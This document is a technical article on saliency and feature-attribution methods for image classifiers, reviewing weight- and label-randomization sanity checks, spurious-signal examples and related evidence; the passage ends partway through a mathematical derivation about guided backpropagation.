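# Saliency maps that miss spurious correlations and ignore the model they explain

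## What saliency maps are and what they are used to check

A saliency map gives each part of a neural network's input, usually each pixel of an image, a score that is meant to show how much that part mattered to the network's output. The scores normally appear as a heat map over the image. In a picture of a bird, for example, the beak and wing might score high and the sky behind it low. A procedure that computes these maps for a trained model is called a saliency method or a feature attribution method. Engineers use the maps to look for faults in their models, and researchers have proposed showing them to doctors next to a computer's diagnosis.

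Two groups of findings give reason to distrust saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods draw nearly the same map after random numbers replace everything the network has learned. Other experiments have found that the maps often fail to reveal a model's reliance on a misleading cue that nobody thought to look for.

### The classifier and its gradient

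An image classifier takes an image $x$, represented as a list of numbers (three per pixel in a colour image, for red, green and blue). It outputs a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, such as "goldfinch" or "school bus", on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score.

The network has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and usually passes the total $z$ through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Engineers choose the architecture (the number and arrangement of the layers) before training. Training then adjusts the weights and biases, which store everything the network learns, until the scores fit the labels on a large set of example images.

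Most saliency methods for images start from the gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ for all the pixels. Each derivative is the rate at which the score for class $c$ changes when the value of pixel $i$ goes up slightly and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the gradient in a single pass from the score back to the image. During this pass, each ReLU lets the gradient through if its input was positive for this image and blocks it otherwise.

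### From the gradient to a heat map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient itself as the map:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Simonyan and colleagues took the idea from linear models. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is roughly linear near any one image, and the gradient serves as the weights. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value among a pixel's three channels. They also used the maps to locate objects, adding a step that cut the object out by colour, and reached an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The winner's error was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues' network had been trained only on image labels, not object locations.

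A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes in the input, so a gradient map can miss an important input where the function is flat. Researchers call this problem saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient map gives the input no importance, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

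Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel:

$$E_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Its inventors wanted sharper maps, according to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. There is also a better reason for it, which is that in a weighted sum the product of weight and value is exactly what a pixel adds to the total. The price is that a pixel with the value zero always scores zero. If zero stands for black, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad*, the map of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

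Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a whole path instead of taking it at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often all black, to the actual image:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

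In the flat example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness.

But how the total is divided among the inputs depends on the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets one half, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets zero and the second gets one. Both results are valid because they come from different comparisons, but the finished heat map doesn't show which baseline was used.

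Raw gradient maps are also speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives jump about over distances too small for a person to see, and they checked this on a pixel of one image by adding noise so faint that the picture looked unchanged; the derivatives moved a great deal. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to average the maps of many noisy copies:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} E(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

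Here $E$ can be the gradient map or another gradient-based map. They chose the noise level by eye, at 10 to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and saw little change with more than 50 copies.

The methods so far all use the true gradient. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed the backward pass itself. Write $z$ for the total that entered a ReLU on the way forward and $R$ for the value that arrives at it on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on if $z$ is positive. An older method, DeconvNet, ignores $z$ and passes $R$ on if $R$ is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both:

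$$R_{\text{passed on}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0] \cdot R$$

The bracketed terms equal 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. If an active unit receives −0.7 from the layer above, ordinary backpropagation sends −0.7 further down and guided backpropagation sends nothing. Guided backpropagation is meant to keep only what raises the score, so that the patterns that activated the higher units stand out. The resulting pictures are crisp. But the rule discards evidence against a class, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

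It also has trouble telling classes apart. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that the guided backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and for "boxer" were almost identical. Their own method, Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where units respond to things like object parts but still keep track of position. The output of this layer is a stack of small grids $A^k$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight for it, and then adds up the weighted grids:

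$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{GC}}(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result separates cat from dog but is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used. Guided Grad-CAM aims for both detail and separation of classes by enlarging the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map:

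$$E_{\text{GGC}}(x) = E_{\text{GC}}(x) \odot E_{\text{GBP}}(x)$$

Three other methods come up often. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score at the output and passes it backwards layer by layer, with each unit dividing its share among its inputs according to what they contributed. Ancona and colleagues proved that, under one common rule for this division, LRP is the same as gradient times input for networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. LRP, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation are together called modified backpropagation methods.

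LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the model's internals. It cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The patches with the largest weights become the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each feature with its average contribution over every order of adding the features one at a time. The exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so SHAP approximates it for images.

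### A worked example, and how to compare two maps

Take the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ at the point $x = (1, 4)$, with a baseline of zero. The output is $3 - 8 = -5$.

The gradient is (3, −2) at every point, so SmoothGrad also gives (3, −2). Gradient times input gives (3 × 1, −2 × 4) = (3, −8). Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, which also gives (3, −8). The Integrated Gradients scores add up to −5, as completeness requires. (Adebayo and colleagues include an extra factor of one half for Integrated Gradients on a linear model, which would make the scores add up to −2.5. The standard definition doesn't have this factor.) Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM don't apply here because the model has neither a ReLU nor a convolutional layer.

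Judged by the size of the gradient, $x_1$ matters more, because a small change in it moves the output further. Judged by contribution, $x_2$ matters more, because it accounts for −8 of the result. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution. Local attribution shows what would happen after a small change to an input, while global attribution shows where the −5 came from. Their heat maps look similar, so they are easy to confuse.

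Experiments on saliency maps often need to measure how much two maps agree, and they usually use one of two measures. One is Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and measures how closely the two rankings match. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. Only the order matters, so a map and a copy with every score halved have a correlation of 1.

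Dropping the minus signs before comparing two maps can greatly change their correlation. In the example, (3, −2) and (3, −8) both put $x_1$ above $x_2$, and the correlation is 1. Without the signs, the maps become (3, 2) and (3, 8), which rank the inputs in opposite orders, and the correlation is −1. Two inputs are far too few for a meaningful correlation, but the same thing can happen with 50,000 pixels, so Adebayo and colleagues report results both with and without the signs.

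The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes closer to measuring whether two pictures look alike. It moves a small window across both images, compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark inside it, and averages the results over all positions. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. To test the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise. The average rank correlation was −0.0005 with signs and 0.0003 without, and the average SSIM was 0.0003. These measures therefore don't give high values to every pair of images. But noise has no shapes, and two maps that both trace the outline of the same bird can score well above zero without having much else in common.

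Researchers also use rank correlation to try to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model computes. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed each time, and correlated those changes with the maps. The correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They took this as evidence that their Grad-CAM methods are more faithful. The results support that claim relative to guided backpropagation, but a correlation of 0.26 is still weak.

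### Spurious signals and the wolf in the snow

Suppose a company trains a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital treats most of the severe cases, and its technicians place a small tag with the hospital's name in the corner of every image. The network can then score well by detecting the tag. Such a feature is called a spurious signal, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful link to the task. Testing on more images from the same two hospitals will not expose the problem, since the tag predicts the label there too, but the network may fail at a third hospital, where it cannot rely on the tag. A network is called a spurious model if testing has confirmed that it relies on such a signal, and a normal model if testing has confirmed that it does not.

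Ribeiro and colleagues found an example of this in text. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the held-out posts. LIME showed that it depended on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of which were from the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, which have no such headers, accuracy was 57.3%. A second classifier, trained without many of these features, did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that generalized worse.

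Their demonstration with images became much better known. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but a husky in snow was classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again with LIME's explanations next to the photographs. The explanation for the misclassified husky highlighted the snow.

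| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Much of the hope that saliency maps can detect spurious signals comes from this example, which has been repeated for years. Wang and colleagues, for instance, retell it as something Ribeiro and colleagues observed in a model, without mentioning that Ribeiro's team had built the model to fail.

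This is rather thin evidence. The same students answered twice about the same ten photographs. No comparison group took a second look without LIME, and none saw explanations of a sound classifier. Nearly half the students had already thought of snow before seeing LIME's explanations. Snow is also an especially convenient signal, because it fills whole patches of the image and is easy to recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME cannot explain a model that calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, since the tint covers the whole picture and no set of patches can represent it.

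Selvaraju and colleagues came closer to a real discovery. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine, and its accuracy fell to 82% on their test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. Nobody had planted the signal, but gender bias is among the first things a researcher would suspect in pictures of doctors and nurses, and counting the men and women in the training images would also have revealed it.

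### Two questions to ask of a map

Designers of saliency methods have often judged them by how sensible the pictures look. Smilkov and colleagues, who had no correct map to compare with, checked among other things whether the highlights fell on the object and stayed off the background. By this standard, a map that correctly showed a model relying on the snow behind the wolf would count as bad. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that when a map looks odd, either the model or the method may be at fault, and they could not think of an experiment that would reliably distinguish the two cases.

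There are two separate questions about a saliency map. The first is whether it depends on the learned model at all, and the second is whether it lets a person discover that the model relies on a spurious signal.

A saliency map can help reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation only if the map depends on the model. Suppose two X-ray networks have the same architecture but different weights and biases, and only one relies on the hospital tag. If a method's maps do not change with the weights and biases, both networks get the same map for the same X-ray. Nobody can then tell from the map which network relies on the tag, even if the map highlights it.

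A saliency map can depend on the model and still miss a spurious feature that the model uses, as the flat function from earlier shows. Let $x$ be the brightness of the tag and let the score for pneumonia be $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The gradient depends on what the model has learned, since changing the 1 inside the ReLU to a 3 changes the gradient at $x = 2$ from 0 to 1. But in the original model, the gradient map gives a tag of brightness 2 a score of zero, even though removing the tag would lower the pneumonia score from 1 to 0.

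Integrated Gradients would highlight the tag in this case, but the person looking at the map could still miss the problem. The tag may be one of several bright spots, with others on the ribs and the heart. Someone who has never heard of hospital tags would have to notice a smudge in the corner and decide to ask about it. If the maps of a normal model also highlight the tag, perhaps because it is a sharp white shape on a dark background, then the highlight is no reason to suspect the model.

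## Experiments that randomize the weights or the training labels

Adebayo and colleagues used two tests to find out whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. The weight randomization test, which research papers usually call the model parameter randomization test, replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. The label randomization test, usually called the data randomization test, trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. Both tests then redraw the map using the same architecture, saliency method and test image, and the method fails if the map does not change.

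### How the weight test works

The main test used Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For 93.9% of the test images, the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Adebayo and colleagues repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or grayscale images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Some of these networks were convolutional, and in the others every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

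The cascading version of the test randomizes the network from the output down towards the image. The first step randomizes only the layer that produces the class scores. Each later step also randomizes the next block down, until no learned values are left. Inception v3 took 17 steps. At each step, the researchers replaced a block's weights and biases, along with the learned numbers that rescale signals between layers, and drew the maps again. They sampled the new values from a normal distribution with its tails cut off. Values from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

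The first step, randomizing the top layer, already ruins the classifier. The lower layers may still respond to feathers and beaks, but the score for "junco" (a small bird) is now a random mixture of those responses. A map that explains the junco score should therefore change at this step.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time and left the rest of the network as trained. They did this because cascading randomization can't show which layer a map responds to, since each step keeps the previously randomized layers random.

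They compared each new map with the original using Spearman rank correlation, with and without signs, and SSIM. They added a measure based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides a map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records which way the boundaries between light and dark run in each cell, and correlates the records of two maps. Maps with the same outlines score high. (The "gradients" in the name are changes of brightness in the picture and have nothing to do with the network's gradient.)

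### Results method by method

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the randomization test. Their maps of a junco did not change at any of the 17 steps, and still showed a crisp picture of the bird when the network had no learned weights left. The smaller networks gave the same result, and the maps also barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized single layers. They found the same thing in a network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays.

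The plain gradient maps did change, and Adebayo and colleagues count the gradient as passing. They also count Grad-CAM as passing, though their measures gave conflicting results for it. On Inception v3, the SSIM of the Grad-CAM maps stayed as high as that of the two failing methods, so Grad-CAM would have failed if judged by SSIM alone. Its SSIM may have stayed high because an enlarged Grad-CAM map consists of a few soft blobs, which look much alike through a window only five pixels wide.

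Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are harder to classify. After several steps of randomization, their maps still showed the shape of the bird, and SSIM, the HOG measure and the rank correlation without signs all reflected this. But the rank correlation with signs dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The scores in the maps had changed thoroughly, though a person looking at the maps could easily have missed the change.

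This can happen, for example, in an image of ten pixels where eight are black, with the value zero, and two form the object. The black pixels score zero whatever the network has learned (for Integrated Gradients, if the baseline is black). If the maps ignore signs, the eight black pixels tie for last place in every map and the two object pixels take the top two places. Even if randomization swaps the ranks of the two object pixels, the rank correlation is still 0.975.

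The scores can also be compared with their signs kept. If one object pixel had a positive score and the other a negative one, and randomization reverses both signs, the correlation is −1. Random gradients are as likely to produce a given set of signs as its opposite, so the correlations average out to zero. In a similar experiment with real images, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same image by each of two unrelated random vectors in place of the gradient. They found that the structure of the image dominated the result, especially in images with many zeros.

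Whether such a map passes depends on how people use it. A program that reads the signed scores would detect the difference between a trained and a random network, but a doctor looking at a heat map without the signs might not.

The researchers' own verdict also changed. Earlier in 2018, some of them had written a shorter workshop paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. It used 200 images per dataset, with the ImageNet photographs drawn from ten varied classes. The rank correlation for the gradient and Integrated Gradients fell at first, but then changed remarkably little as the middle of the network was randomized. They concluded that random and trained networks give similar explanations, and did not make an exception for the gradient. Gradient times input changed the most of any method. In the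 longer paper, which also answers objections from Sundararajan and Taly, the gradient passes and gradient times input is one of the doubtful cases. The two papers agree fully only about guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and for the other methods the verdict depends on the choice of comparison.

Both papers point out that a random network still carries much information about the picture. The workshop paper cites an experiment by Alain and Bengio, who reached a test error of only 2% on handwritten digits using features from a random network. The architecture can preserve shapes and edges before any training. A map that barely changes after randomization may therefore contain information about the architecture and the image, though not about the training.

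### Training on shuffled labels

Unlike a network with random weights, which nobody would deploy, the network in the label randomization test has been fully trained. Its training labels are shuffled, so one picture of a 3 may be labeled 7 and the next labeled 1. No rule connects shapes with labels any more, so the network can only memorize the images one by one.

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled MNIST and Fashion-MNIST labels until they matched those labels on more than 95% of the training images. On new images these networks did no better than chance. The researchers then compared maps of the same test images from a network trained on the true labels and one trained on the shuffled labels. They give the example of a network trained to diagnose patients from CT scans. If its maps stay the same when it is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses instead, they do not explain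 how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, where a person would expect them. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many signs changed but the outline of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake these for maps of a sound network.

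This evidence is more limited than that from the weight test because it comes from small networks and tiny pictures, without an ImageNet version. The digits also stand on a black background, so multiplying by the input preserves their outline whatever the network has learned. Those two methods therefore do badly on this test, but they might do better on colour photographs.

### The edge detector

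Some saliency maps changed little even when the network lost everything it had learned. To investigate what these maps show, Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no training data and no model. For three photographs, its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. The most similar maps, as measured by SSIM, came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that had failed the weight test.

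Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied a photograph by the output of the edge detector, which left only the edges, and computed new maps from the result. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the old ones, so these methods apparently depend mostly on the edges in the image. They traced part of this to convolution, since even a network with a single small filter produced edge-like maps.

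The comparison also helps explain why people found such maps convincing. The sharp edges in a photograph of a bird include the outlines of its beak, eye and wing, which are the parts a person would expect a bird classifier to use. A viewer who sees the beak highlighted then assumes that the classifier used it. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias.

An edge detector would highlight some spurious signals, such as the white letters of the hospital tag on an X-ray. Someone who tested it only on a network known to rely on the tag would think it had detected that reliance.

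A saliency map that looks like the output of an edge detector can still be faithful, because the network may rely on edges. The resemblance counts against guided backpropagation because its maps still look this way when the network's weights are random.

### More methods and other kinds of networks

The 2018 experiments did not show whether guided backpropagation was a special case. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested a wider range of methods on VGG-16, an older and simpler ImageNet network. They treated randomization as a bug that could happen in practice, when faulty code overwrites some of a model's weights before anyone uses it. As in 2018, they randomized the weights from the top layer down.

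Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Deep Taylor, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and one variant of LRP all gave maps that barely responded to the weights of the higher layers, whether judged by eye or by measurement. These are all modified backpropagation methods, and Adebayo and colleagues note that they mostly add up positive contributions. Combining contributions this way is the mathematical cause of the failure. Not every method in this family fails, since the researchers do not list the LRP variant closest to gradient times input among the failures. The finding is specific to the higher layers, but these layers turn general visual features into the class decision that the maps are meant to explain.

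Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, concluded that the outcome of these checks depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. An object detector finds the objects in a scene and draws a box around each, so a saliency map can explain either the class decision or the position of any side of the box. They tested three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and the newer EfficientDet-D0) with guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each.

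They used 15 images and scored the maps mostly by eye. Each combination of detector and method gained a point for each of several signs of change, such as a different texture after randomization, and lost a point for each bad sign, such as a map that looked like an edge detector's. The highest possible score was 7.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
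|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, and without ReLUs guided backpropagation is the same as the gradient. Guided backpropagation's perfect score of 7 in the first row is therefore another pass for the gradient and doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. This overlap between the two methods accounts for much of the detector's apparent effect.

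The results for Faster R-CNN also show a weakness of SSIM. With random weights, the guided backpropagation maps turned into a checkerboard pattern. The pattern shifted across the image as more weights became random, but SSIM stayed high because the checkerboards resembled each other.

Padmanabhan and colleagues draw somewhat inconsistent conclusions. In the discussion of results, they write that all the methods pass the weight test. In the conclusion, they write that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the weight test and the label test. But they ran the label test only on SSD, using sonar images of marine debris, and no method failed it. For some objects, the maps differed only in intensity and texture. The study is good evidence that a result from one architecture may not carry over to another, but it is rather weak evidence about which detectors people can explain.

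### The failure returns in new methods

The problem has not fully disappeared since researchers learned of it. Several papers from 2026 ran the weight randomization test on new methods, with mixed results.

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks without negative weights, which leaves the output unchanged. They then compute maps from the two parts. The three resulting methods, SplitLRP, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, are named after the older methods they adapt. For the weight test, they randomize the last three layers of VGG-16, which contain most of its weights, and compare the maps on 566 photographs. The table gives the average similarity between the maps before and after randomization, so a low number means that the map changed when the weights did. For each Split method, it gives the range over several settings.

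| Method | HOG similarity | Spearman, with signs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| SplitCAM | 0.724 to 0.804 | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.148 to 0.319 |
| SplitGrad | 0.677 to 0.795 | 0.149 to 0.711 | 0.091 to 0.306 |

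SplitLRP ranked the pixels in almost the same order whether the last three layers had trained or random weights, but its SSIM fell to about 0.5. The most likely explanation is that the scores changed in size but not in order, which affects SSIM but not rank correlation. SSIM alone would suggest that SplitLRP is more sensitive to the weights than Integrated Gradients is, which is clearly wrong.

Zimmermann and Loho acknowledge the failure. They explain that without negative weights nothing cancels, so the values grow enormously on the way through the network and changes in the last layers hardly affect the result. But they overstate the results of their other two methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad. They write that maps from these methods are less similar to the originals after randomization than maps from all the older methods, particularly in Spearman correlation and SSIM. This is true of SSIM,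 but gradient times input has a lower Spearman correlation than every setting of both methods, and most of the older methods do better on the HOG measure.

SplitLRP did well in other parts of the same paper. In its best setting, the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 87% of the photographs, compared with 68% for ordinary LRP. A researcher who judged the methods by this test would have preferred SplitLRP, even though it ignores the last three layers.

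*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a partial failure. It describes LRP as a game in which two players choose routes from the class score back to the pixels, and the map records where the routes end. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the basic version of the game is mathematically the same as a common form of LRP. After full randomization, its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of all the methods tested, and a HOG similarity of 0.469. On VGG-16, another form of LRP had a rank correlation of 0.341 and a HOG similarity of 0.457.

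The same paper also measures how much the routes themselves change, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two networks use the same routes with the same probabilities and 1 if they share no routes. The routes changed sharply once the first layer was random and soon differed about as much as those of two entirely random networks. The backward calculation therefore depends on the weights, but much of that dependence is lost when the method adds up the routes to make a heat map. This is useful to anyone who wants to repair LRP, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the heat map, and the paper acknowledges that the maps still fail.

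The choice of measure can also make a map seem insensitive to the model's weights when it isn't. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) tests a small transformer for medical images that produces its own map as part of each prediction. After Angelakis randomized all the weights, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, where 1 means that the maps are proportional. But the overlap between the top tenth of the patches in each map was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, so the map had changed almost completely.

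Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps with only positive scores. If two patches score (10, 11) before randomization and (11, 10) after it, their ranking has reversed, but the cosine similarity is 220/221, or 0.995. Of the methods Angelakis tested, Integrated Gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628.

These papers also measured how stable the maps are under slight image noise, and researchers usually count stability as a virtue. SplitLRP had the most stable maps in Zimmermann and Loho's main comparison on VGG-16. On the vision transformer, the game-based version of LRP that kept the most structure after randomization was also the most stable under the strongest disturbance. In Angelakis's comparison, a control that assigned scores at random got a perfect 1.000 for stability. A method can evidently produce stable maps by depending little on the model, so a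 good stability score means little unless the method also passes the weight-randomization test.

The doubtful methods passed the randomization test most clearly in a study of weather forecasting. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to a network that predicts the weather on a global grid. The study randomized all the network's weights five times with different random numbers, then compared the trained network's saliency maps with those of the random networks, and the random networks' maps with each other.

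The second comparison, between two random networks, shows how much agreement to expect without any learning, because the networks have the same architecture and see the same input but neither has been trained. This is a stricter baseline than the pure noise used in the 2018 experiments. The trained weather network's maps resembled the random networks' maps less than the random networks' maps resembled each other. This held for both methods, on 50 forecasts picked at random and on 50 with especially large errors. The maps also had almost no spatial correlation with the input.

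Lucatelli and colleagues note that this goes against the poor reputation of Integrated Gradients in randomization tests. Their inputs are not photographs but 166 fields of quantities such as temperature and wind, scaled so that zero means the average. These fields contain no object, such as a bird on a dark background, whose outline could remain after multiplying by the input. They also used ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of rank correlation, because the millions of scores close to zero would have inflated the rank correlation. So the failures of Integrated Gradients on images are at least partly due to the kind of input.

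### The same control on sparse autoencoders

Researchers have since applied randomization to sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal signals as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, such as legal language or the names of cities. To check this at scale, they have another language model describe each feature, then score how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

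In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The automated interpretability scores were similar whether the transformers had trained or random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines in which part of the autoencoder was random.

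Neither experiment tests a saliency method or makes it more or less likely that a particular heat map depends on the weights. With guided backpropagation, the explanation itself stays the same after randomization. In the experiment by Heap and colleagues, the score stays the same, but the features of the trained and random transformers could be entirely different and still be equally easy to describe. The closer parallel is with the scores people use to rank saliency methods, such as how often a map points at the object. If an explanation of a random network can get the same score, a high score is no evidence that the explanation reflects anything the network learned.

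## Why some methods ignore the weights

Guided backpropagation can draw a sharp picture of a bird even when the layers used to tell birds from buses contain only random numbers. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed mathematically that this method, and usually DeconvNet, approximately redraws the input image. Several forms of LRP lose information about the upper layers because they multiply many matrices that contain no negative numbers. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients do keep information about the weights, but the outline of the image hides it from viewers.

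### Redrawing the image from random filters

Nie and colleagues start with a small random network that has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU after each filter, and a final layer that adds up the results into class scores. A filter is a small grid of weights $w$, and it responds to any patch $y$ of the same size for which $w \cdot y$ is positive. Every weight in the network is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

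Write $v_i$ for the weight that connects filter $i$ at one patch to the class score. Guided backpropagation gives that patch the scores

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(v_i, 0)\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\; w_i$$

The plain gradient has $v_i$ in place of $\max(v_i, 0)$. DeconvNet keeps $\max(v_i, 0)$ but leaves out the condition that the filter responded.

Take a patch of two pixels, $y = (1, 0)$, and eight filters. The filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each once with $v = 1$ and once with $v = -1$.

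| Method | Filters in the sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) and (1, −1), each added once and subtracted once | (0, 0) |
| DeconvNet | All four directions, added once | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) and (1, −1), added once | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns a brighter copy of the patch. The filters that respond all have a positive dot product with the patch, so their components along the patch add up, while their components perpendicular to it cancel. For another class, different filters would have positive values of $v$, but about half the values would still be positive, so the result would be much the same.

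A random network doesn't have such a tidy set of filters, but with enough of them the sum comes close to $N$ times its average. Because $v$ and $w$ are independent, the average is a product of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v, 0)] \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\, w\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

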